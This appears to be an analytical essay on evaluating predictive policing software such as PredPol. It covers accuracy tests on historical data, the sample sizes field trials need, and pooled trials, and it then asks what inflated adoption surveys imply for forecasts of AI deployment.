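Almost no rules require a good test of the software, so a department has to insist on one itself. It should test accuracy first, because it can do so on old records without sending out patrols.

The department gives the vendor its crime records up to a certain date and withholds the later ones. The vendor's software forecasts each day of the later period, using only the crime reports that would have been available by then. An analyst picks the same number of boxes, choosing those with the highest average crime over the previous 12 months. An outsider then counts how many crimes fell inside each map's boxes. OMB warns federal agencies that this kind of test can go wrong if the vendor trains its software on the test data.

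Only crimes that one map caught and the other missed can tell the two apart. Suppose 4 percent of crimes fall only in the software's boxes and 2 percent fall only in the analyst's. The department needs about this many crimes to detect the difference reliably:

**7.8 × (0.04 + 0.02) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,200**

The 7.8 comes from the usual statistical standards, explained below. In about ten months of 2018, Plainfield had 336 crimes of the types PredPol forecast, or roughly 410 a year. At that rate, even a town that small has about 1,200 such crimes in three years of records.

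The council can also use the result to estimate what the software is worth. Suppose 10 percent of crimes fall in the software's boxes, as they did in Plainfield, and 7 percent fall in the free map's boxes. The software's boxes would then contain about 12 more crimes a year. If patrols prevent 16 percent of the crimes in the boxes, the average in the newest review of hot spot policing, using the software would prevent about two more crimes a year than using the map. Plainfield's subscription cost $15,500 in its second year, so it would be paying nearly $8,000 for each additional crime prevented. Many councils would decide against buying on that estimate, without needing a field trial.

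### What a fair field trial would look like

If the software passes, the department still needs to know whether it reduces crime. Before the trial starts, the evaluator should publish which crimes will count, where and for how long, and how large a fall would justify the price. Otherwise, it is too easy to search the results afterwards for an encouraging figure. In Shreveport, the 35 percent fall came from one part of the data, after the main comparison had not shown a reduction.

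The department should test the software's map against the 12-month map. Each week, it randomly assigns one of the two maps, formatted identically, to each district's officers. Officers should spend the same amount of time in the boxes whichever map they have, so that differences in patrol time don't affect the comparison.

The patrol records need more care than they got in Los Angeles, where the totals included parked cars and visits of a few seconds. GPS can supply the times if the evaluator sets a minimum visit length and excludes police stations. The department should also record every stop, search and arrest in both sets of boxes, including the set on the map that officers did not receive that week. The founders' study of arrests lacked the count for that set.

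Someone without a stake in the company should run the analysis and be free to publish it, whatever it shows. The contract should also end on a fixed date unless the council votes to renew it after reading the results. Many departments decided whether to keep the software only when a grant or licence ran out. A planned end date would also force a decision, but the council would have evidence to base it on.

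### How many crimes a trial needs

Suppose a department wants to test the 7.4 percent fall in crime that PredPol's founders reported. It would usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size, and no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the software makes no difference. Together, these standards require the true effect to be at least 2.8 times the typical size of a chance difference. (The 7.8 in the accuracy test is 2.8 squared.)

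If crimes are independent, a group that expects N crimes will typically vary by √N, and the difference between two such groups by √(2N). A fall of 7.4 percent is 0.074 × N crimes. Setting that equal to 2.8 × √(2N) gives:

**N = 2 × (2.8 / 0.074)² ≈ 2,900**

The trial therefore needs about 2,900 crimes under the software's map and 2,900 under the rival map. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many crimes. The founders' trial had about 2,000 under each map, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 9 percent or more between the software and the analysts.

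The table shows how long a trial would take in one town with Plainfield's 410 crimes a year, and in 60 such towns together. The smaller effects also come from the founders' trial. Its patrol data implied an advantage over analysts of roughly 4 percent, while the actual difference in total crime between the two sets of days was 1 percent.

| Fall in total crime | Crimes needed under each map | One town | Sixty towns |
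|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 2,900 | 14 years | 12 weeks |
| 4% | 9,800 | 48 years | 10 months |
| 1% | 157,000 | 765 years | 13 years |

A town like Plainfield can't test the software on its own. A big Los Angeles division could test the claimed 7.4 percent effect in about two years, but it would need about a century to test for a 1 percent effect.

These figures are minimums because one crime can set off others, which makes crime totals vary more than the formula assumes. If every five crimes set off one more, as in the founders' simulations, a trial that compared whole districts would need about 4,500 crimes under each map to detect a 7.4 percent fall. Switching maps week by week within each district would keep lasting differences between districts from affecting the comparison, although the effect of one week's patrols may carry over into the next.

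Risk scores for people can be easier to test, at least in a very large city. The independent researchers' model showed that it is possible in Chicago to list people who have a 13 percent risk of being shot within 18 months. If a support service halved that risk, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to detect the effect, so it would have to reach slightly beyond the 500 people those researchers ranked highest. The trial would choose at random who got the service first, which is fair when there aren't places for everyone. The Chicago police refused to choose the names on their first list at random.

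### Sharing one trial

In a pooled trial, every department follows the same rules and one evaluator combines the results. The towns do not need to resemble each other, because the evaluator compares, within each town, the weeks when police use the software with the weeks when they use the map. Pooling also makes it harder for the company to advertise only the towns where crime fell.

PredPol could have supported such a trial at little cost, because it already had every customer's crime reports and patrol data on its servers. It could have sent each department the 12-month map in half of the weeks, chosen at random, and passed the data to an outside evaluator. If the average customer had about as much crime as Plainfield, a trial run when PredPol had more than 60 customers would have tested its best-known claim within a few months. The company had little reason to offer a trial that might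 show a free map worked as well as its software, and no customer was large enough to insist on one.

A state or federal agency could pay for forecasting software only in departments that join the trial. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, pays for some new medical procedures only when patients take part in a study. In Britain, PoliceAI could set the same condition. A grant the size of Shreveport's, split between 60 departments, would give each about $8,600, roughly half of Plainfield's yearly subscription.

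### The objection that testing is too slow

Police leaders argue that they can't wait for every question to be settled. Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, said in June 2026 that forces should not have to wait for legislation whenever they want to use a new technology, and Cardoso agrees with him on that point. Trials draw similar complaints because they take months, an evaluator may cost more than the licence, and the vendor may replace the software before the results come out. The Chicago police dismissed RAND's study of their first list partly because they were already using version 5.

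The delay does little harm with place-based forecasts, because officers can patrol from a hot spot map in the meantime. Residents lose only the benefit the software would have added, and the accuracy test gives a rough upper limit on that. The trial doesn't take officers off the street, since it changes only which map they use. When the vendor releases a new version, the department can rerun the accuracy test on the same old records in a few days.

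The cost is a better objection. A small town that spends $50,000 to check a $15,500 subscription has probably wasted its money, even if the answer is useful to other towns. If it can't join a pooled trial, it should run the accuracy test, which mostly takes an analyst's time, and keep using its own map unless the software is much more accurate.

Trials also cannot settle every objection. Berry told MPs that, besides concerns about accuracy and bias, there was reason to oppose predictive policing because it infringes people's right to be presumed innocent. That is a weak argument against using a map of burglaries to decide where to send a patrol car, but a much stronger one against a list of names. A council could accept that a score predicts shootings very well and still refuse to let the police use it to decide whom to arrest.

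## What does the episode teach about forecasting AI deployment?

For years, people could cite a figure of 70 percent as evidence that predictive policing would soon be normal. Catalyst's *Cities Should Look At Los Angeles’ History of Big Data Policing* (2019), a commentary published by the Independent Institute think tank, said that 70 percent of departments expected to adopt PredPol within five years. PredPol had about 50 customers at the time. The figure seems to come from surveys by an organisation of police chiefs, which covered something much broader than one company's product.

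### What 70 percent of departments said

The Police Executive Research Forum's *How Are Innovations in Technology Transforming Policing?* (2012) describes a March 2011 survey. Seventy percent of the 70-odd agencies that replied said they already used predictive policing, and 90 percent planned to use more of it over the next five years. But Operation LASER had not yet begun, and Los Angeles tried its prototype of PredPol only that year, so most of the departments that said yes must have meant something other than this kind of software.

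The Forum had defined predictive policing as "the advanced use of information/technology to predict and prevent crime", which covers almost anything a crime analyst does with a computer. When asked for details, 24 agencies named crime mapping software, 16 said they used predictive policing to stop serial offenders, and 15 used sortable records to decide where to send officers. The Forum put the number of users at 69, which is hard to reconcile with 70 percent of 70-odd agencies, or about 50. With either number, fewer than half of the users named even mapping software.

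The claim that about 70 percent of departments planned to adopt or expand predictive policing usually comes from a later survey by the Forum, published in 2014. That figure combines departments buying their first forecasting program with those that already had maps and wanted better ones.

In November 2015 Wynyard Group, which sold crime analysis software, published a survey of more than 300 police chiefs, investigators, analysts and other officials. Slightly more than a third of agencies already used "crime-fighting software", according to the trade magazine Baseline, and more than 90 percent of respondents expected it to become an industry standard. But Wynyard had surveyed individuals, and several of them may have worked for the same agency. The forecast was also too vague to be proved wrong, since nearly any database could count as crime-fighting software. Police Magazine's *Survey* (2015)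 reported from the same answers that most agencies still used decades-old techniques. Wynyard went into administration eleven months after publishing the survey.

### How many departments used it

Upturn made a narrower count in August 2016, five months after the Forum's five-year forecast ran out. It found that at least 20 of the country's 50 largest police forces had used a predictive policing system, and at least 11 more were exploring one. The largest forces were the most likely to buy such systems, and the 20 included any that had already stopped using them. Upturn also cited sources suggesting that 150 or more departments might be moving towards the systems through "pilots, tests, or new deployments".

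The later counts are of PredPol's customers, which Motherboard put at more than 60 in early 2019 and MuckRock estimated at 50 that March. The United States has about 12,000 local police departments, so 60 customers would be about one department in 200, although they included the Los Angeles department.

| Date | Result | What the count included |
|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | 70% of 70-odd agencies | Any advanced use of data to predict and prevent crime |
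| November 2015 | Just over a third | Any "crime-fighting software" |
| August 2016 | 20 of the 50 largest forces | Had ever used a predictive system |
| Early 2019 | 50 to 60 departments | PredPol customers |
| 2018 to 2021 | 38 agencies | Received PredPol forecasts for at least six months |
| Spring 2024 | 2% of Michigan local governments | Officials who believed that their police used predictive tools |

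Much of the table's drop from 70 percent to 2 percent comes from changing definitions, and nobody asked the same departments the same question twice.

The federal Bureau of Justice Statistics eventually asked a better question in its *2020 Law Enforcement Management and Administrative Statistics (LEMAS) Survey*. It asked departments whether they used data for predictive policing, "using computer models to predict where crime will occur", and listed hot spot analysis separately, so departments could no longer count ordinary crime maps as forecasting. The question left out forecasts about people, such as Chicago's list, and did not cover how often departments used the forecasts, although the survey's question about licence-plate readers and other equipment specified regular use. The summary of the Bureau's *Local Police Departments, Procedures, Policies, and Technology, 2020* (2023) gives figures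 for training, immigration checks and complaint boards, but none for predictive policing.

Even a precise question can produce an undercount once the label has become embarrassing. Speakers at the National Academies workshop in 2024 noted that people describe such tools as "automated", "dynamic" or "data-driven" rather than "predictive". In 2011 a chief had a reason to call a crime map predictive, because the word was fashionable and grants were available, but ten years later even a chief with a forecasting program had a reason to avoid the word.

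### Contracts, pilots and grants

A forecaster who avoided the surveys and looked at what departments were doing could still have been misled. Contracts did not show that officers used the software, since Plainfield paid for forecasts that its officers hardly looked at. Accurate forecasts would not necessarily reduce crime, and Shreveport's trial found no significant difference. Grant-funded use did not show that departments would continue without the grants, and Chicago's police dropped the scores after theirs ran out.

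Pilots were the hardest evidence to interpret, because anyone counting them in 2014 would have scored Atlanta and Palo Alto the same. Atlanta tried PredPol in two zones in 2013. Crime fell by 8 percent in one and 9 percent in the other while rising in the zones without the software, according to the R Street Institute, and the department adopted it citywide. Palo Alto began its own trial the same year and had stopped by 2015.

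The number of departments that plan to adopt a product, sign a contract or renew one is only an upper limit on the number that use it effectively. Suppose 100 departments plan to adopt a product, half of them sign a contract, half of those renew it with their own money, and officers follow the forecasts in half of those. That leaves about 12 departments, without showing whether crime fell in any of them. These proportions are invented, but the police record gives no reason to think that departments almost always move from one step to the next. Departments also rarely checked whether the software worked. One police user told the Better Cities Project that the system was "just kind of delivered in our laps", and none of the more than 50 agencies in a survey the project described in 2020 said it had examined whether the software was effective.

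### The same survey on licence-plate readers

Licence-plate readers are cameras, usually on police cars, that check passing plates against lists of stolen or wanted vehicles. In the Forum's 2011 survey, 71 percent of agencies used them and 85 percent planned to acquire them or use more. The figures for predictive policing were 70 and 90 percent. Judging by police chiefs' stated plans, predictive policing had slightly better prospects.

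License plate readers spread among police departments and stayed in use. Cynthia Lum and colleagues (2016), in *National Survey of LPR Use*, found that 59 percent of agencies with at least 100 officers had them by mid-2014, about three times as many as several years before. *The rapid diffusion of license plate readers in US law enforcement agencies* (2018) put the share at two-thirds or more. Both surveys drew representative samples of larger agencies. The Forum had found 71 percent three years before Lum's survey, which suggests that its respondents were unusually large agencies or unusually keen adopters. Its figures for predictive policing were probably too high as well.

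Even for plate readers, the chiefs were too optimistic about scale. They expected, on average, that a quarter of their cars would carry one within five years. The departments that responded to the Forum had an average of 949 officers. With one car for every two or three officers, a quarter of the fleet would be roughly 100 cars. The 2018 paper found an average of about eight readers per agency. Its sample included smaller departments, but that is unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference.

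| Technology | How far it spread |
|---|---|
| Licence-plate readers | At least two-thirds of agencies with 100 or more officers by 2018 |
| Body-worn cameras | About half of all US agencies by 2016 |
| Facial recognition | 13% of respondents' agencies in a trade magazine survey |
| Predictive policing | 20 of the 50 largest forces had tried it by 2016 |

The camera figure comes from Nix, Todak and Tregle. The facial recognition figure comes from Police Magazine, where nearly all respondents whose agencies used the technology reported local opposition. A forecaster in 2011 who expected predictive policing to spread as plate readers did would have predicted that most large departments would have it within ten years. Using computerised crime mapping, which had spread quickly through the larger departments by 2001, would have led to the same forecast. A forecaster who used facial recognition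 as the model would have expected a small and contested market, which is much closer to what happened.

Plate readers more likely did well because officers can see them work than because there was better evidence that they were effective. Lum and colleagues describe departments buying them when research on whether they reduced crime was limited and inconclusive. When a plate reader flags a stolen car, the officer can see the car, but an officer who deters a burglar by sitting in a PredPol box never finds out. Plate readers also improved more on the alternative. Without a plate reader, an officer has to read plates by eye and check them one at a time, while a department without PredPol could use a hot spot map that was nearly as good and cost nothing extra.

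In 2011, a forecaster could have asked whether the people using the software would be able to tell that it worked, and how well the methods it would replace already worked, but the survey contained neither answer.

### Was it only a matter of time?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a general theory of slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products companies build with them, and both from the slower process of people taking up the products and organisations adapting to them. The later stages go only as fast as institutions can change, however fast the methods improve. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are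 dangerous.

Counting users can also be misleading. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, and total use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, so these figures are out of date, but PredPol's customer list obscured the same distinction between how many use a tool and how much they use it.

Some of the evidence from police departments fits Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. Milpitas, for example, had too few officers to act on its forecasts. The National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing* describes most small and mid-sized agencies as "just starting out and moving forward cautiously" with AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

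The benefits of predictive policing did not arrive later, as a lag would imply. Kent's police had five years to learn to use the forecasts and still could not show a fall in crime. Slow institutions were an obstacle, but removing that obstacle would have revealed only a small benefit.

The technology also did not improve. PredPol kept selling a formula its founders had published in 2011. Forecasters who expect little from today's AI because predictive policing disappointed are assuming that today's products won't improve either.

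The people selling and buying predictive policing software were far too optimistic about it, but it has been a mistake to assume the same of AI forecasts in general. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly all had been too low. The general public and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, missed by the most. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

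Usage-based AI revenue is good evidence that customers use a model and are willing to pay for it, though weaker evidence of how much they benefit. AI companies charge many of their business customers this way, and they earn almost nothing from such a customer if nobody there uses the model. PredPol charged a flat annual fee whether or not officers opened the map, and grants often paid it. Total AI revenue in 2026 could still include many subscriptions that buyers will regret. The police departments that dropped forecasting took between one and nine years to do so, and in a fast-growing market new customers can hide the loss of old ones.

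### From more code to more software

Programming, where AI use is heavy, has a similar gap between use and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. At the 180 percent figure, each unit of coding activity produced less than half as many releases as before.

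Some of the missing output may come later, or may be improvements that are never released separately. Users also have limited time to try new software, whoever writes it. Still, a forecast of the number of releases based on the amount of code would have been off by a factor of two.

In Southwest Los Angeles, the software's boxes held about 60 percent more crime than those on a simple weekly map, but patrolling them would have prevented only about 0.3 percent more of the division's crime, about one two-hundredth of the gain in accuracy. Programmers' releases rose 30 percent, about a sixth as much as their activity. Both comparisons show the risk of judging results by an intermediate measure, but a 30 percent rise in releases is a large gain, while a 0.3 percent fall in crime is too small for any department to notice.

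### Which forecasts the case bears on

The history of predictive policing is most useful for judging forecasts that public bodies will adopt a particular AI product and keep using it. It suggests that stated plans, pilots and announcements are weak evidence that this will happen, especially when a grant pays for the product and its users can't see whether it works. Tools that score patients, pupils or benefit claimants for staff to follow up are much like PredPol, because staff must find time to act on the advice and nobody can see the harm it prevents.

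AI that does the work itself is a different case. Patrolling the areas that PredPol flagged took up officers' time, whereas a program that drafts their reports saves time, and they can read each draft and judge it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that careful checking reduces the time saved. But a department can measure that reduction in a week, while it could not have measured PredPol's effect on burglary in ten years.

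The case provides almost no evidence about how capable AI will become, how much money its makers will earn or how many people will use it at home, which are the quantities forecasters have been underestimating. Someone could accept all of Todd's findings and still doubt that a given police department will benefit from its next subscription.

The episode does not show that police will avoid tools with undemonstrated benefits, since license plate readers spread despite thin evidence. A forecast of which tools departments will buy is a poor guide to which will reduce crime, and vice versa.

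In spring 2024, University of Michigan researchers asked the state's local governments whether the police serving them would use predictive tools, such as AI that helps anticipate or assess crime. CLOSUP's *Likelihood of using predictive policing tools* reports that 2 percent said the police already did, 17 percent thought it likely in the near future, 30 percent thought it unlikely and 51 percent didn't know. If everyone who thought it likely is right, use will grow more than ninefold. The 2011 survey is a reason to start from the 2 percent instead, and to find out how many of those departments pay for the tools themselves and have renewed at least once.
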